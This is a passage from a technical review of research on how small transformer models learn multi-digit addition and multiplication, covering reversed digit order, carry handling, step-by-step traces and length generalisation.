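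Lee and colleagues' plain model levelled off at slightly over 85% accuracy on sums of up to three digits, even with 10,000 training examples. The reversed model improved abruptly between 1,000 and 4,000 examples and was close to 100% from about 2,500. Their own test showed that the dollar signs added in the reversed format account for part of this gap.

Lee and colleagues explain the sudden improvement by comparing it with matrix completion, which can fill in the rest of an addition table once it has enough entries. On two-digit sums, matrix completion and NanoGPT both began to succeed at about 1,500 examples. But the table is the same whether the model writes the answers forwards or reversed, so the comparison cannot explain why reversal helps.

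Results on longer numbers fit the carry explanation better. Lee and colleagues trained separate models on sums of up to 5, 7 and 10 digits. In plain order, longer numbers required more training examples, while in reversed order the number required stayed roughly constant. They also took models that could add k-digit numbers and taught them to add numbers with one more digit. The reversed models needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples of the new length, with no clear increase as k grew, whereas the plain models needed more each time. An extra column in a reversed sum repeats a familiar step, so it makes sense that it is easy to learn, but the models still needed examples of the new length.

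### What happens when earlier digits are wrong

Lee and colleagues also tested how much each digit depends on the digits already written. They gave trained models a three-digit sum with the first two digits of the answer filled in, then checked the third. In one version of the test both filled-in digits were random, and in the other only the second was wrong, off by 1.

| Error in the earlier digits | Plain, correct | Plain, within 1 | Reversed, correct | Reversed, within 1 |
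|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 49.88% | 61.55% | 81.26% | 100% |
| Second digit off by 1 | 99.85% | 100% | 90.47% | 100% |

The reversed model was never off by more than 1. It evidently added the two operand digits correctly every time, and a wrong earlier digit could only cause an error in the carry.

The plain model's result on random digits is more surprising. Its third digit is the units digit, which does not depend on a carry or any other column, yet the model got it wrong half the time. It had apparently learnt to make the units digit fit the digits before it. In training, though, those earlier digits are always correct, so some errors are to be expected from any model when they are random.

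The reversed model does not follow Zhou and colleagues' rule exactly. With random operands, a model that followed it would get the carry wrong in about 5% of sums after random errors and about 7% after errors of 1. The measured rates were 18.7% and 9.5%, so the trained model must have relied on the written digit in some columns where the operand digits alone determine the carry.

### Which digits the model learns first

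In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained NanoGPT models on a million sums of four numbers from 0 to 999, such as 349+102+382+907=1740, and tracked the error rate of each answer digit during training. In both plain and reversed order, the models learnt the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, whereas a child starts with the units and moves left. The models learnt the digits in the same order when they added only two numbers, and when the operands were reversed too. The plain model also learnt faster overall.

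Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how easily a model can learn different patterns from the data. If one of the four numbers begins with 9, the total is likely to be large, so a model can start to predict the thousands digit from a rough idea of size. Knowing that one number ends in 9 gives no information about the last digit of the total, because the other three final digits are random, so a model has to combine all four correctly to do better than chance. Knowing the carry that leaves a column makes that column easier to learn. For instance, a carry of 3 means that most of the column's digits are large, so each of them correlates with the answer digit.

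To test this account, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. In reversed order, the thousands digit comes last, so the model cannot use it when writing the other digits. Yet the model failed to learn any of them. It also failed when they kept the correct thousands digit but did not train the model to predict it. Errors on the other three digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from random guessing. Randomising the units digit did not stop the model from learning the rest. Learning to predict the high digits therefore seems to build something in the network that it needs to predict the low ones.

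This is good evidence against the idea that reversal works by making a model learn the columns from right to left. It isn't evidence against the carry rule, because the order in which a model learns the digits need not match the order in which it later computes them. The rule also works when adding four numbers, because comparing a column's total with its written digit still reveals the incoming carry.

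Zhao and colleagues' finding of faster learning in plain order is harder to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' results. Their main task was adding four numbers instead of two, and they used a hundred times as many examples as Lee and colleagues' largest three-digit training set. They also measured training time, whereas Lee and colleagues varied the number of distinct examples. These differences might explain the conflict, for example if reversal helps most when examples are scarce, but there is no direct evidence for this. Zhao and colleagues also tested addition only at trained lengths, so their results do not show which order extends better to longer numbers.

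### Finding a good order automatically

Researchers chose reversed order because they already knew how carries work. Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, tried to find a good order without that knowledge. They briefly train a small transformer on examples whose answers are in many different orders, then rank the orders by how well the model predicts the answers in each. A single run can compare about 10,000 orders. Since 20 digits can be arranged in more than two quintillion ways, the search first moves whole blocks of digits. For short answers, it then rearranges the digits within each block.

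In multiplication, carries also move from right to left. For 10-digit products, the search started from random orders and found the fully reversed one, which gave 100% accuracy after full training, compared with 72.9% for plain order. For 20-digit products, the scores were 98.2% and 9.7%, but this search started from orders that already had some structure. A search from random orders at 12 digits did not find the reversed order, and the order it chose gave 51.4%, no better than plain order. The test numbers were no longer than those in training, so these are in-distribution gains.

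Sato and colleagues also studied systems of four quantities that change over time, where each new value depends on earlier values of the others. They compared four orders that put every value after the ones it depends on. In one system, two of these orders gave 100% accuracy and the other two gave 0%. Putting values in such an order, as reversed addition does, therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn the task.

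The method also assumes that the order a model learns fastest early in training will be the best by the end. It might well have selected plain order for Zhao and colleagues' sums of four numbers.

### New lengths still fail

Reversing the output is not enough for a model to generalise to unseen lengths. The clearest sign comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained a reversed-output model only on one-digit and three-digit numbers. It failed on both two-digit and four-digit numbers.

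Carries cannot explain the failure at two digits. Every step in a two-digit sum also occurs in a three-digit sum, and the carry chains are shorter. But the operand digits are in unfamiliar places. Consider the first step, when the model has just read the equals sign and needs the two units digits. The second number's units digit is always one token back. The first number's is three tokens back if the second number has one digit, and five if it has three:

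| Sum | Token four places before the equals sign |
|---|---|
| `$8+7=` | Dollar sign |
| `$128+7=` | Tens digit, 2 |
| `$8+367=` | Plus sign |
| `$128+367=` | Plus sign |
| `$28+67=` | Units digit, 8 |

The first four rows cover every combination of lengths in the training data. The model never has to use the token four places back in any of them, but in a two-digit sum that token is the units digit it has to add. A model that had learnt to find the digit just before the plus sign would have no difficulty, whereas one that had learnt distances would add the wrong digits or ignore the right one. Lee and colleagues did not examine which digits their model used, so this explanation is the most likely one but is not established.

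Lee and colleagues report that none of their models, in any format, could add numbers longer than those in training.

### Random sums and hard carries

One has to remove the position problem to see what reversal contributes to length generalisation. Zhou and colleagues did this with index hints, the markers that label each digit's place. They trained models on random sums in both orders, with 20 runs for each training length, and tested them on 50-digit sums.

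Models trained with either digit order generalised well to random 50-digit sums. On the hard-carry test, most of the reversed models were perfect once they had trained on sums of more than 40 digits, while the plain models did not generalise at all. The plain models also took longer to learn the sums in their training data.

Random training sums prepare a reversed model for hard-carry sums better than they prepare a plain one. In a hard-carry sum, every column after the units has operand digits that total 9 and receives a carry. A reversed model can handle this by repeating a single step: if the previous column's operand digits totalled 9 and its output digit was 0, that column produced a carry. A random 40-digit sum contains about two columns of this kind, so the model gets plenty of practice at the step. A plain model needs practice on the whole chain of carries at once, and a random sum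 almost never contains a long chain.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the training data to include more long carry chains. For each sum, they chose the chain's length at random, from zero up to the full length of the number, and picked digits to produce it. About half of the 40-digit sums then had chains of 20 columns or more. With this balanced carry sampling, both plain and reversed models generalised strongly to longer hard-carry sums.

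A model can therefore learn to add in plain order, following long carries from the front of the number as the carry-lookahead method suggests, if its training sums require it. Reversing the output removes the need to follow carries this way, so ordinary random sums are enough. Both solutions depend on someone knowing how carries work, and in these experiments both also relied on index hints.

### Plain and reversed order with different position encodings

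Zhou, Alon and colleagues compared plain and reversed digit order using four ways of handling position: FIRE, Kerple, rotary encoding and no encoding. All the models had index hints and trained on numbers of up to 40 digits. The models using reversed order generalised further in every case. The choice of encoding also mattered a great deal, since a model using plain order with FIRE did about as well as one using reversed order with rotary encoding. The operands were reversed along with the answer, so some of the improvement could come from easier matching of digits.

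The plain model with FIRE became less accurate beyond 60 digits. Zhou, Alon and colleagues suggest that it probably couldn't handle longer carries. But their test sums were random, and a short lookahead lowers accuracy on random sums only gradually. A steep fall would suggest that the model was also failing to match up the right digits to add.

During training, plain models improved gradually, while reversed models improved suddenly after a period of little progress. Zhao and colleagues also saw sharper jumps in reversed order. Zhou, Alon and colleagues overstate what happens when they describe the sudden improvement as the moment the model learns the right algorithm, because their ten runs varied widely on longer sums.

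Models with the other three encodings often stopped too early on long sums. Reversed order may make this more likely, as Nogueira and colleagues suspected with T5, because the model has to detect when the operand digits have run out.

### Training on the model's own answers

If a model can add numbers slightly longer than those in its training data, its answers can serve as training data for the next length. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used this idea to extend reversed addition from 16 digits to about 100. They reversed the operands as well as the answer, and used a 14-million-parameter model with no position encoding or index hints.

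They first trained the model on two million correct sums of 1 to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 new sums of 17 digits, and they added these answers to the training data without checking them. After further training on the combined data, the model answered 50,000 sums of 18 digits, and so on, one digit at a time. Half the examples in each round of training came from the newest length. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits.

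The same procedure took models from copying strings of 10 digits to copying strings of more than 120. Copying involves no carries, so the procedure must help models track position or stop at the right point.

The models with index hints went straight from 40 digits to 100. This model instead extends its range one digit at a time, more than 80 times, so it has trained on 99-digit sums by the time it reaches 100 digits, although no person or program supplied the correct answers. Someone still has to provide the longer questions and increase their length slowly enough for the model to keep up.

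Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the accuracy of the answers the model trained on with its accuracy on sums one digit longer. The second figure was usually lower, so mistakes tend to accumulate from one round to the next. In reversed addition, however, the answers were accurate enough for the process to continue without filtering. As the numbers grew, a rising share of the wrong answers were too short, which again suggests that reversal does not remove the difficulty of stopping in the right place.

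Plain addition was less stable. A model that started from sums of up to 10 digits deteriorated after a few rounds and then collapsed. The researchers fixed this by discarding answers much shorter than the longest answer in the same batch, which does not require knowing the correct sums. With this filter, the model was still above 98% accurate on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

The plain model's score on random sums does not show that it learnt to handle carries of any length, because a model with a short lookahead could score almost as well. Its own answers would also do little to teach it a longer lookahead, because sums that need one are rare and it would often get them wrong.

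## Step-by-step traces: when they extend to longer numbers and when they break

Adding two n-digit numbers by column takes n sequential steps, because each column needs the carry from the one before. In a step-by-step trace, the model writes down the carry after each column, so its next pass only has to read that carry, add two digits and write the result. Zhou and colleagues compare this to unrolling a loop, because it replaces one prediction that needs n sequential steps with n predictions that need one step each. They argue that a transformer can change its internal state only in the limited ways that attention allows, but has much more freedom in what it adds to its text.

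Reversed answers already use this idea to some extent, since the model can work out each carry from the digits it has written. In a trace the carry is there to read. This is the short trace for 286+617=903, where A is the digit to write and C is the carry:

| Column | Digits to add | Latest carry in the text | Total | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 and 7 | None | 13 | `A->3 , C->1` |
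| Tens | 8 and 1 | 1 | 10 | `A->0 , C->1` |
| Hundreds | 2 and 6 | 1 | 9 | `A->9 , C->0.` |
| Answer | | | | `903` |

The tens digits total 9, which is the difficult case for a model writing in plain order, but here the model reads `C->1` from the line above. The last line needs no arithmetic, but the model must copy the correct A digits from bottom to top and stop at the right point. For each column, it must also find the next two digits in the question. The trace therefore handles the carries but leaves the position problem, and the extra text creates more opportunities for position errors.

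### Gains at trained lengths

Lee and colleagues' NanoGPT learnt three-digit addition perfectly from about 2,000 examples with short traces and from 1,000 with detailed traces. It needed more than twice as many examples with reversed answers as with short traces, and it never reached 100% accuracy with plain answers.

The ranking changes if we count tokens instead of examples. At 64 tokens each, 2,000 short traces contain 128,000 tokens, while 1,000 detailed traces contain 281,000. Even 5,000 reversed sums would contain only 75,000. Lee and colleagues found that the reversed format needed the fewest training tokens.

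Traces also helped models learn a new length without losing the old ones. Lee and colleagues took models that could add numbers of up to three digits and trained them further on four-digit sums only. The plain model lost its ability to add shorter numbers. The model with detailed traces got slightly worse at three-digit sums at first, then recovered while it learnt the four-digit ones.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the digits, the carries or both in the short traces with random ones, but kept the final answers correct. The model needed more examples but still reached full accuracy, so it must have learnt to ignore the random steps and work from the operands. A model trained on correct steps may still use them, but a right answer at the end of a trace is weak evidence that the model followed the trace.

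### The dropped digit

Detailed traces did not help on longer numbers. Lee and colleagues trained a model on such traces for sums of up to three digits, then gave it 8465+3541, which is 12006. The model copied the operands as `[8,4,6]` and `[3,5,1]`, leaving a digit out of each. It then correctly added 846 and 351 column by column and answered 1197.

They next supplied more and more of the correct trace and let the model finish it:

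| Correct text supplied | Where the model went wrong | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | Copied the operands as 846 and 351 | 1197 |
| Both operands and their lengths | Began adding 846 and 354 | 1200 |
| The units column as well | Skipped the tens column | 1196 |
| All but one of the steps | Listed the digits 2, 0, 0, 6 as 2, 0, 6 | 1006 |
| Every step, including the list 2, 0, 0, 6 | Left out a 0 when copying the list | 1206 |

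In the last row, the model only had to copy four digits and put the final carry in front. Showing it a complete four-digit example first did not help either. Asked for 1946+3598, it added 194 and 358 and answered 552. When it also had every step for this sum, it wrote 554 instead of 5544.

The column arithmetic is right in all seven cases, but each answer has three digits, plus a leading 1 if there is a final carry, as if the sum were a three-digit one. The model had learnt to add columns, but also to always use three of them. Shen and colleagues' models, trained on up to ten digits without random spaces, failed in much the same way.

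Compounding errors cannot explain this collapse. The model could write a three-digit trace of about 258 tokens without a mistake, and a four-digit trace has only one more column.

Nye and colleagues had more promising results with traces in 2021. Their direct-answer models failed completely on nine- and ten-digit sums, but models that wrote out their steps had some success. Lee and colleagues point out that this worked only in models with more than 100 million parameters, about ten times as many as NanoGPT has. Nye and colleagues' models had also trained on ordinary text and on longer sums, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

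### Learning the step but not when to stop

A longer sum has more digits to read and needs more steps. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with a puzzle about loops. The model receives 24 points joined by 24 arrows and has to decide whether the arrows lead from one marked point to another. Its trace follows the arrows from the first point, naming each point, until it reaches the second point or returns to the start.

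The path always took six steps in training and 12 in the test, but the puzzles had 24 points and 24 arrows in both. The model soon became perfect on six-step puzzles but failed on the longer ones. Every step is the same kind of lookup, so the model's behaviour evidently depended on the length of the trace.

This is a harsh test, because every training path had the same length and the model could fit the data by learning to take exactly six steps. Zhou and colleagues' counting models also failed to generalise when all their training sequences had one length. Training on traces of more varied length might have worked better, though Lee and colleagues' model was trained on numbers of one to three digits and still failed on four-digit numbers.

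Zhou and colleagues tested what their counting models had learnt by replacing the correct count with random numbers and checking what the models wrote next. Counting is almost a pure trace, since each number is the previous one plus 1. The models almost always added 1 to the last number, even in sequences longer than those in training. However, models trained on short sequences often failed to stop when they reached the final number, and some stopped before it. A model can therefore learn a step that works on longer sequences without learning a stopping rule that does.

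### Some natural steps are hard

People find it natural to start a subtraction by checking which number is larger. Lee and colleagues tested whether this is a good first step for a transformer, using two detailed traces for subtraction. For 128−367, the main steps are:

| Stage | Subtract first, fix the sign later | Compare first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go straight to the columns | `128<367`, so work out 367−128 and make it negative |
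| Units | 8−7=1 | 7−8+10=9, borrow 1 |
| Tens | 2−6+10=6, borrow 1 | 6−2−1=3 |
| Hundreds | 1−3−1=−3 | 3−1=2 |
| End | −300+61=−239 | −239 |

The second version did considerably worse, even though the test numbers were no longer than those in training. Most of its errors came from misjudging which number was larger, while the column steps were usually right. To compare the numbers, the model has to find the leftmost column where they differ before it has written any intermediate results. The first version leaves the sign until the end, when the last column has already determined it.

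Lee and colleagues wrote traces for sines and square roots using standard methods of successive approximation. These traces helped much less than those for addition and subtraction, probably because each step requires exponentiation or division, which may be as hard as the original problem.

Zhou and colleagues compared two traces for parity. The better one uses index hints. For the string 00110, the full text is:

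```
a0b0c1d1e0>+c-d+
```

The trace starts with a plus sign for "even". It then gives the marker of each 1 and switches the sign each time, so a final plus means the number of 1s is even. At each step, the model only has to find the next 1 and switch the sign. Some models trained on up to 30 bits were perfect on 50 bits, and all models trained on up to 40 bits were.

The other trace gives the last digit of the number of 1s, followed by the parity. It is much shorter, and the final step is easy because the model only has to tell whether that digit is odd or even. But the model has to count all the 1s in a single prediction. It learnt more slowly with this trace, and no run generalised much to 50 bits.

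A trace can also reduce accuracy on longer inputs when the task was easy without one. Zhou and colleagues trained models to find the mode, the most common symbol in a sequence. Direct answers worked well on longer inputs, and even models trained on at most ten symbols had a median accuracy of 50% on sequences of 60. Adding a trace that required sorting slowed training and made the final answers less accurate on longer sequences. A second trace, which avoided sorting by listing symbols in order of appearance, also did worse than no trace. The mode has a short RASP-L program, so a direct answer was already easy for a transformer, and the traces added harder intermediate predictions. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that traces do not always improve length generalisation, and that their format matters a great deal.

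### How many tokens each step depends on

Abbe and colleagues propose a measure, "globality", that helps to explain which steps are easy. It is the smallest number of tokens that a model must combine to predict noticeably better than chance when it already knows how often each symbol occurs. The parity of the first 100 bits in a random string of 200 has a globality of 100, because any 99 of those bits give no information about the answer. If the model writes the parity after each bit, each prediction needs only the last parity and the next bit, so the globality falls to 2.

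With a trace of this kind, Abbe and colleagues' models easily learnt the parity of the first 200 of 400 bits. The researchers conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn a task from scratch only if its globality stays constant as the input grows. For a version of the loop puzzle, and under some technical assumptions, they prove that training fails both when the model answers directly and when it can write intermediate tokens but isn't trained on what those tokens should be. Such tasks therefore require training on useful steps, not just room for extra text. The random steps in Lee and colleagues' experiment did less harm because models can learn three-digit addition without any steps.

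A trace with low globality is easy to learn but may not work on longer problems. The trace for the loop puzzle has a globality of only 3, yet it failed when the path grew from 6 steps to 12. To handle longer problems, the model must also be able to find the few tokens it needs at each step in the same way, however long the trace is.

### Hiding the earlier steps

Abbe and colleagues enforce this consistency with what they call an inductive scratchpad. They divide the trace into states, each containing everything needed to produce the next one. While the model writes a new state, it can attend only to the question and the latest state. They also renumber the positions as if the latest state came straight after the question, so later steps have the same layout as early ones.

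With this change, models trained on the short paths in the loop puzzle could also solve the longer ones. For addition, Abbe and colleagues designed two traces of this kind. The one that extended further moves the numbers instead of moving through them. Here it is for 46+98=144, where the letters are random filler and the dollar sign marks where each number begins or the answer ends:

| State | First operand | Second operand | Answer so far | Carry |
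|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `fs$46` | `ih$98` | `$kckn` | 0 |
| After the units | `6fs$4` | `8ih$9` | `4$kck` | 1 |
| After the tens | `46fs$` | `98ih$` | `44$kc` | 1 |
| End | | | `144$kc` | |

At each step, the model adds the rightmost digits of the two operands, then moves those digits to the front. When both operands end in a dollar sign, no digits are left, so the model writes any final carry and stops. The model can therefore find the next digits and decide when to stop by checking the end of each operand.

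The other trace keeps the operands still, with blanks scattered between their digits, and writes the position of each digit before using it. These are the median results over ten runs:

| Task and trace | Trained up to | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, moving the operands | 4 digits | 26 digits |
| Addition, writing positions | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Parity, writing positions | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits, depending on the run |

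Going from four digits to 26 is a large gain, but it is less impressive than it sounds because Abbe and colleagues padded every operand in these experiments to fill the space for a 30-digit number. A 26-digit question was therefore no longer than a four-digit one and used no new positions. The model still had to take more steps and handle digits where it had mostly seen filler. It also could not go beyond 30 digits without a wider layout. Abbe and colleagues say that some such arrangement was unavoidable with absolute positions, and expect that relative positions would need less of it.

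They note that Shen and colleagues' step-by-step format resembles the moving-operand trace but lets the model attend to all the earlier steps. That format extended only from 10 digits to 12 or 13. This suggests that hiding the earlier steps matters, although the two studies also differ in model size and in how they write the question.

### Traces copied from a machine

Hou and colleagues (2024) modelled the steps in their traces on those of a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, moves one cell left or right, and follows a fixed table of rules. Since any algorithm can run on such a machine, the same style of trace could in principle work for any task. Each step is also local, because it depends only on the current symbol and the machine's internal state.

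In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) include this work among several studies that extended arithmetic to two or three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. They object that Hou and colleagues' traces also contained the machine's changes of internal state, so the transformer only had to memorise an algorithm it had been shown. A milder form of this objection applies to the other traces in this section, since each spells out a method that a person chose.

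Papazov and colleagues' own system is shown less in training but does much better. It is a non-transformer network with only 8,900 parameters that moves around a grid, reading and writing one cell at a time. They trained it on 225 decimal sums of at most three digits, showing it the symbols and moves of an expert program but not the program's internal states. They found no errors on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, which took about 12 million operations, and could not test longer ones because they ran out of memory.

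Each length was tested on only ten random pairs and 100 pairs of numbers made of one repeated digit. Papazov and colleagues also gave the network exactly as many internal dimensions as the expert program had states. Even so, the result shows that training on the steps of short sums can produce a method that works on numbers hundreds of times longer. The grid probably explains much of the difference from transformers, because this network reaches the next digit by moving one cell at a time, whereas a transformer has to pick that digit out of the whole text.

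### Adding more numbers

Sums can also grow by having more operands. The group that introduced position coupling combined its shared place-value labels with a trace. For 57+48+96=201, the full text in Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, is:

```
057+048+096=000>750>501>102
```

After the equals sign, the model writes the running total after each number, with the digits reversed: 0, 57, 105 and 201. Each step adds one new number to the last total, whereas without the trace the model would have to combine a digit from every operand to write each digit of the answer. It still has to identify which number comes next, so a second set of labels matches each operand with the running total that includes it.

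The models trained on 2 to 10 operands of up to 10 digits each, and Cho and colleagues tested them on up to 30 operands of up to 30 digits. They varied the trace and the labels separately:

| Method | Result beyond the trained range |
|---|---|
| Labels without a trace | Almost no correct answers |
| Trace without labels | Barely solved 13 operands of 12 digits, failed at 13 operands of 13 digits |
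| Trace and labels, six layers | At least 67.8% at every size tested |
| Trace and labels, two layers | At least 90.0% at every size tested |

These are median scores, and an answer counts as correct only if every token of the trace is also correct. The results showed no clear trend with model size, so Cho and colleagues do not think two layers are better in general.

The results for parity were similar. Models that answered directly fell to chance accuracy just beyond their training lengths. Models that wrote a trace of running parities, with ordinary ways of handling position, managed strings of up to 35 bits. Adding shared labels made them nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

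The attention patterns fit this account. A model without a trace attended to 11 places at once when adding 11 numbers. In a model with both the trace and the labels, each attention head mostly attended to no more than one token in the question and one in the trace. Cho and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer with four heads can do the whole task this way, even when the number of operands and the number of digits grow exponentially with the size of its vectors.

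The trace keeps the number of tokens that matter at each step small and constant, and the labels mark where those tokens are. In Abbe and colleagues' moving-operand trace, the fixed layout shows the model where to find them. Lee and colleagues' detailed trace also has easy steps, but nothing in it helps the model find a fourth digit. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks with a known, well-defined structure, and that designing the traces and labels still relies heavily on intuition.

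### The price of a longer output

Traces make the output much longer. The short addition trace takes about 13 tokens per digit, so a 100-digit sum needs about 1,300 tokens, compared with about 100 for a reversed answer. Abbe and colleagues' moving-operand trace rewrites both padded operands at every step. In the 30-digit layout, this takes roughly 100 tokens per column, or about 2,600 for a 26-digit sum. Hiding earlier steps reduces how much text the model attends to, but the model still has to generate every step.

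The extra length also makes an error somewhere in the output more likely. If errors are independent and each token has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a 100-token output, such as the reversed answer, is entirely correct about 90% of the time, and a 1,000-token output is entirely correct only 37% of the time. The short trace for a 100-digit sum would be entirely correct just 27% of the time.

An error can also spread. A wrong digit in one of Cho and colleagues' running totals carries into every later total, because the model adds each new number to the total it has already written. Zhou and colleagues accept that a model working from its own output will always have some "noise floor", though they expect that larger models, more data and longer training can lower it.

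The error rate per token can already be quite low. To add 30 numbers of 30 digits, Cho and colleagues' models have to write 1,023 tokens without a mistake. If errors were independent, the two-layer model's accuracy of at least 90% would mean no more than about one wrong token in 10,000.

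## Multiplication: why reversing the digits is not enough

In reversed addition, each answer digit depends on two new operand digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Multiplication is harder because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other, and most of the products fall in the middle columns. A model that starts with the units still reaches each column after the one that supplies its carry, but it has much more to add up.

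A partial product is the product of one digit from each number. Number the columns from the right, this time starting from 0, so that `a_0` and `b_0` are the units digits. The partial product `a_i × b_j` then belongs in column i+j. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the rule for column k in essentially this form:

```
s_k = sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k
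t_k = s_k + r_(k-1)        (the running sum)
c_k = t_k mod 10           (the digit to write)
r_k = floor(t_k / 10)      (the carry to the next column)
```

No carry enters column 0. For 78×96=7488, the calculation goes like this:

| Column | Partial products | Their sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8×6 | 48 | 0 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 8×9 + 7×6 | 114 | 4 | 118 | 8 | 11 |
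| 2 | 7×9 | 63 | 11 | 74 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | None | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Column 1 produces a carry of 11. In 9999×9999 the largest carry is 35, and the maximum rises by 9 with each digit added to both factors.

When a carry can exceed 9, the digit just written no longer determines the next carry. Suppose a model has written a 4 in column 2 and needs the carry into column 3. The partial product in column 2 is 63, so the carry into column 2 must have ended in 1. If it was 1, the carry into column 3 is 6, and if it was 11, the carry into column 3 is 7. The correct carry can still be computed, but the model also has to use the partial products in column 1, which add up to 114 and so carry at least 11 into column 2.

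The number of partial products is a bigger difficulty. Multiplying two four-digit numbers produces 16, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them in columns 0 to 6. For two 20-digit numbers, column 19 contains 20, so a single answer digit depends on every digit of both numbers. Reversing the digits does not change this. Multiplication is also outside AC⁰, the class of shallow circuits that can do addition, because it requires adding up a list that grows with the input.

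### Reversal and traces at trained lengths

Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT to multiply numbers of up to two digits. With 3,000 plain examples, nearly a third of all possible pairs, the model got only 4.58% of the test problems right. Training it on addition, subtraction, sines and square roots as well raised this to 14.28%. Lee and colleagues call reversing the digits "not particularly effective in multiplication", although they write in the caption to their graphs that it improves every operation. Reversal probably did improve multiplication slightly.

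A detailed trace helped far more. For 12×36, the model works out 12×6=72, then 12×3=36, shifts the second result one place to get 360, and adds the two to get 432. Each multiplication step uses only one digit of 36, so no column in that step has more than one partial product.

Reversal can help more than this. Sato and colleagues searched for good digit orders and found that reversal gave large gains on products of 10 and 20 digits, again at lengths seen in training. But several of the models described below fail at four-digit multiplication even though they write everything in reverse.

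### Larger problems than those in training

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications with direct answers. These were 80% of all problems up to 3×3 and 4×2 digits, with the rest split equally between validation and testing. The model was highly accurate on new problems of these sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

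Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on traces of long multiplication for problems of up to 3×2 digits. It was nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on and failed completely on larger ones. They kept training to see whether the models would show grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They made 60 passes through the direct answers, which cost $50,000, and 40 through the traces, which cost $40,000. Neither model improved on larger problems.

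GPT-3 can put several digits in one token, which might have caused the failure. To check, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from random weights on 90 million problems of up to 4×4 digits, with one token per digit. It could not answer 3×3 test problems correctly, so multi-digit tokens are not the whole explanation.

Models often got some digits right in an otherwise wrong answer. Dziri and colleagues explain this by measuring how much of the uncertainty about an answer digit disappears when one knows just two operand digits. These are their figures for 4×4 multiplication, where the answer has eight digits, counting a possible zero at the front:

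| Answer digit | Operand digits known | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | The first digit of each number | 79.3% |
| Second | The first digit of each number | 8.8% |
| Seventh | The last digit of each number | 10.1% |
| Eighth | The last digit of each number | 100% |

No pair listed for the four middle digits removes more than 1%. A model can therefore learn the outer digits from simple patterns, but it has to combine many digits to do much better than guessing on the middle ones.

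Dziri and colleagues conclude that transformers match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning a general procedure, and that writing out the steps cannot fix this. The second claim is stronger than their evidence, because a model that had learnt the steps but could not find the extra digits of a longer number would fail in the same way. Lee and colleagues' model failed like this when it dropped a digit from its addition trace.

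### Adding a few long examples

Jelassi and colleagues found that relative position encodings extended addition from five digits to 15 but barely helped with multiplication. They trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits. When the first number had six digits, the best score was 12.2% with one-digit multipliers, 16.9% with two-digit multipliers and zero with three-digit multipliers. At seven digits, every model scored zero.

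The failure with one-digit multipliers may be due to the positions of the digits. In these researchers' addition problems, padding kept matching digits a fixed distance apart, but no padding can do that when one digit must be multiplied by every digit of the other number. The number of partial products cannot be the cause, because with a one-digit multiplier each column has only one, and the carry never exceeds 8.

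The models did much better when the task needed fewer digits. The best model scored 100% on 35-digit numbers when asked for just the last two digits of the product, which depend only on the last two digits of each number.

For full products, Jelassi and colleagues found that including a few long examples in the training data, which they call priming, could make up for the missing generalisation. When they replaced 50 of the 5,000 training examples with 35-digit ones, the model reached nearly 100% accuracy at multiplying both 5-digit and 35-digit numbers by 3-digit numbers. With fewer than 25 long examples it failed at 35 digits, while ten were enough for six-digit numbers. Retraining an already trained model on long examples took about 1,000 of them and made it lose the ability to multiply five-digit numbers.

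Although there were only 50 long examples, the model processed 75,000 long problems in all. Jelassi and colleagues drew new second numbers during training, so the 50 examples appear to be 50 long numbers, each paired with many different multipliers.

Priming also worked only at the lengths it included. A model primed with 35-digit numbers could multiply 35-digit numbers but not, say, 20-digit ones, and one primed with even lengths learnt only even lengths. The researchers reached over 95% accuracy at every length from 6 to 35 by priming with 500 long examples spread across those lengths. As Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, this is not strictly a test outside the training distribution. A primed model has trained on the longest numbers in the test, so it has not generalised by the definition of length generalisation used for addition. But it needs surprisingly few long examples,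 which suggests that most of what it learns from short problems carries over once it has some practice with the new layout.

### Taking the steps away during training

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used traces to teach models to give direct answers. They first trained a model to write out all its steps, then deleted the trace a little at a time from the beginning, training the model further after each deletion. The final model answers without writing the steps it learnt from, which is called implicit chain of thought.

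For 12×34=408, with every number reversed, the training text changes like this:

| Stage | Text after the question |
|---|---|
| Full trace | `84+063=804` |
| One token removed | `4+063=804` |
| Three tokens removed | `063=804` |
| All six removed | `=804` |

For 12×34, the trace contains 12×4=48 and 12×30=360. At each stage, the model has to do only slightly more of the calculation internally than before. Deleting tokens from the end of the trace worked less well than deleting them from the start, and deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data worked less well than deleting eight.

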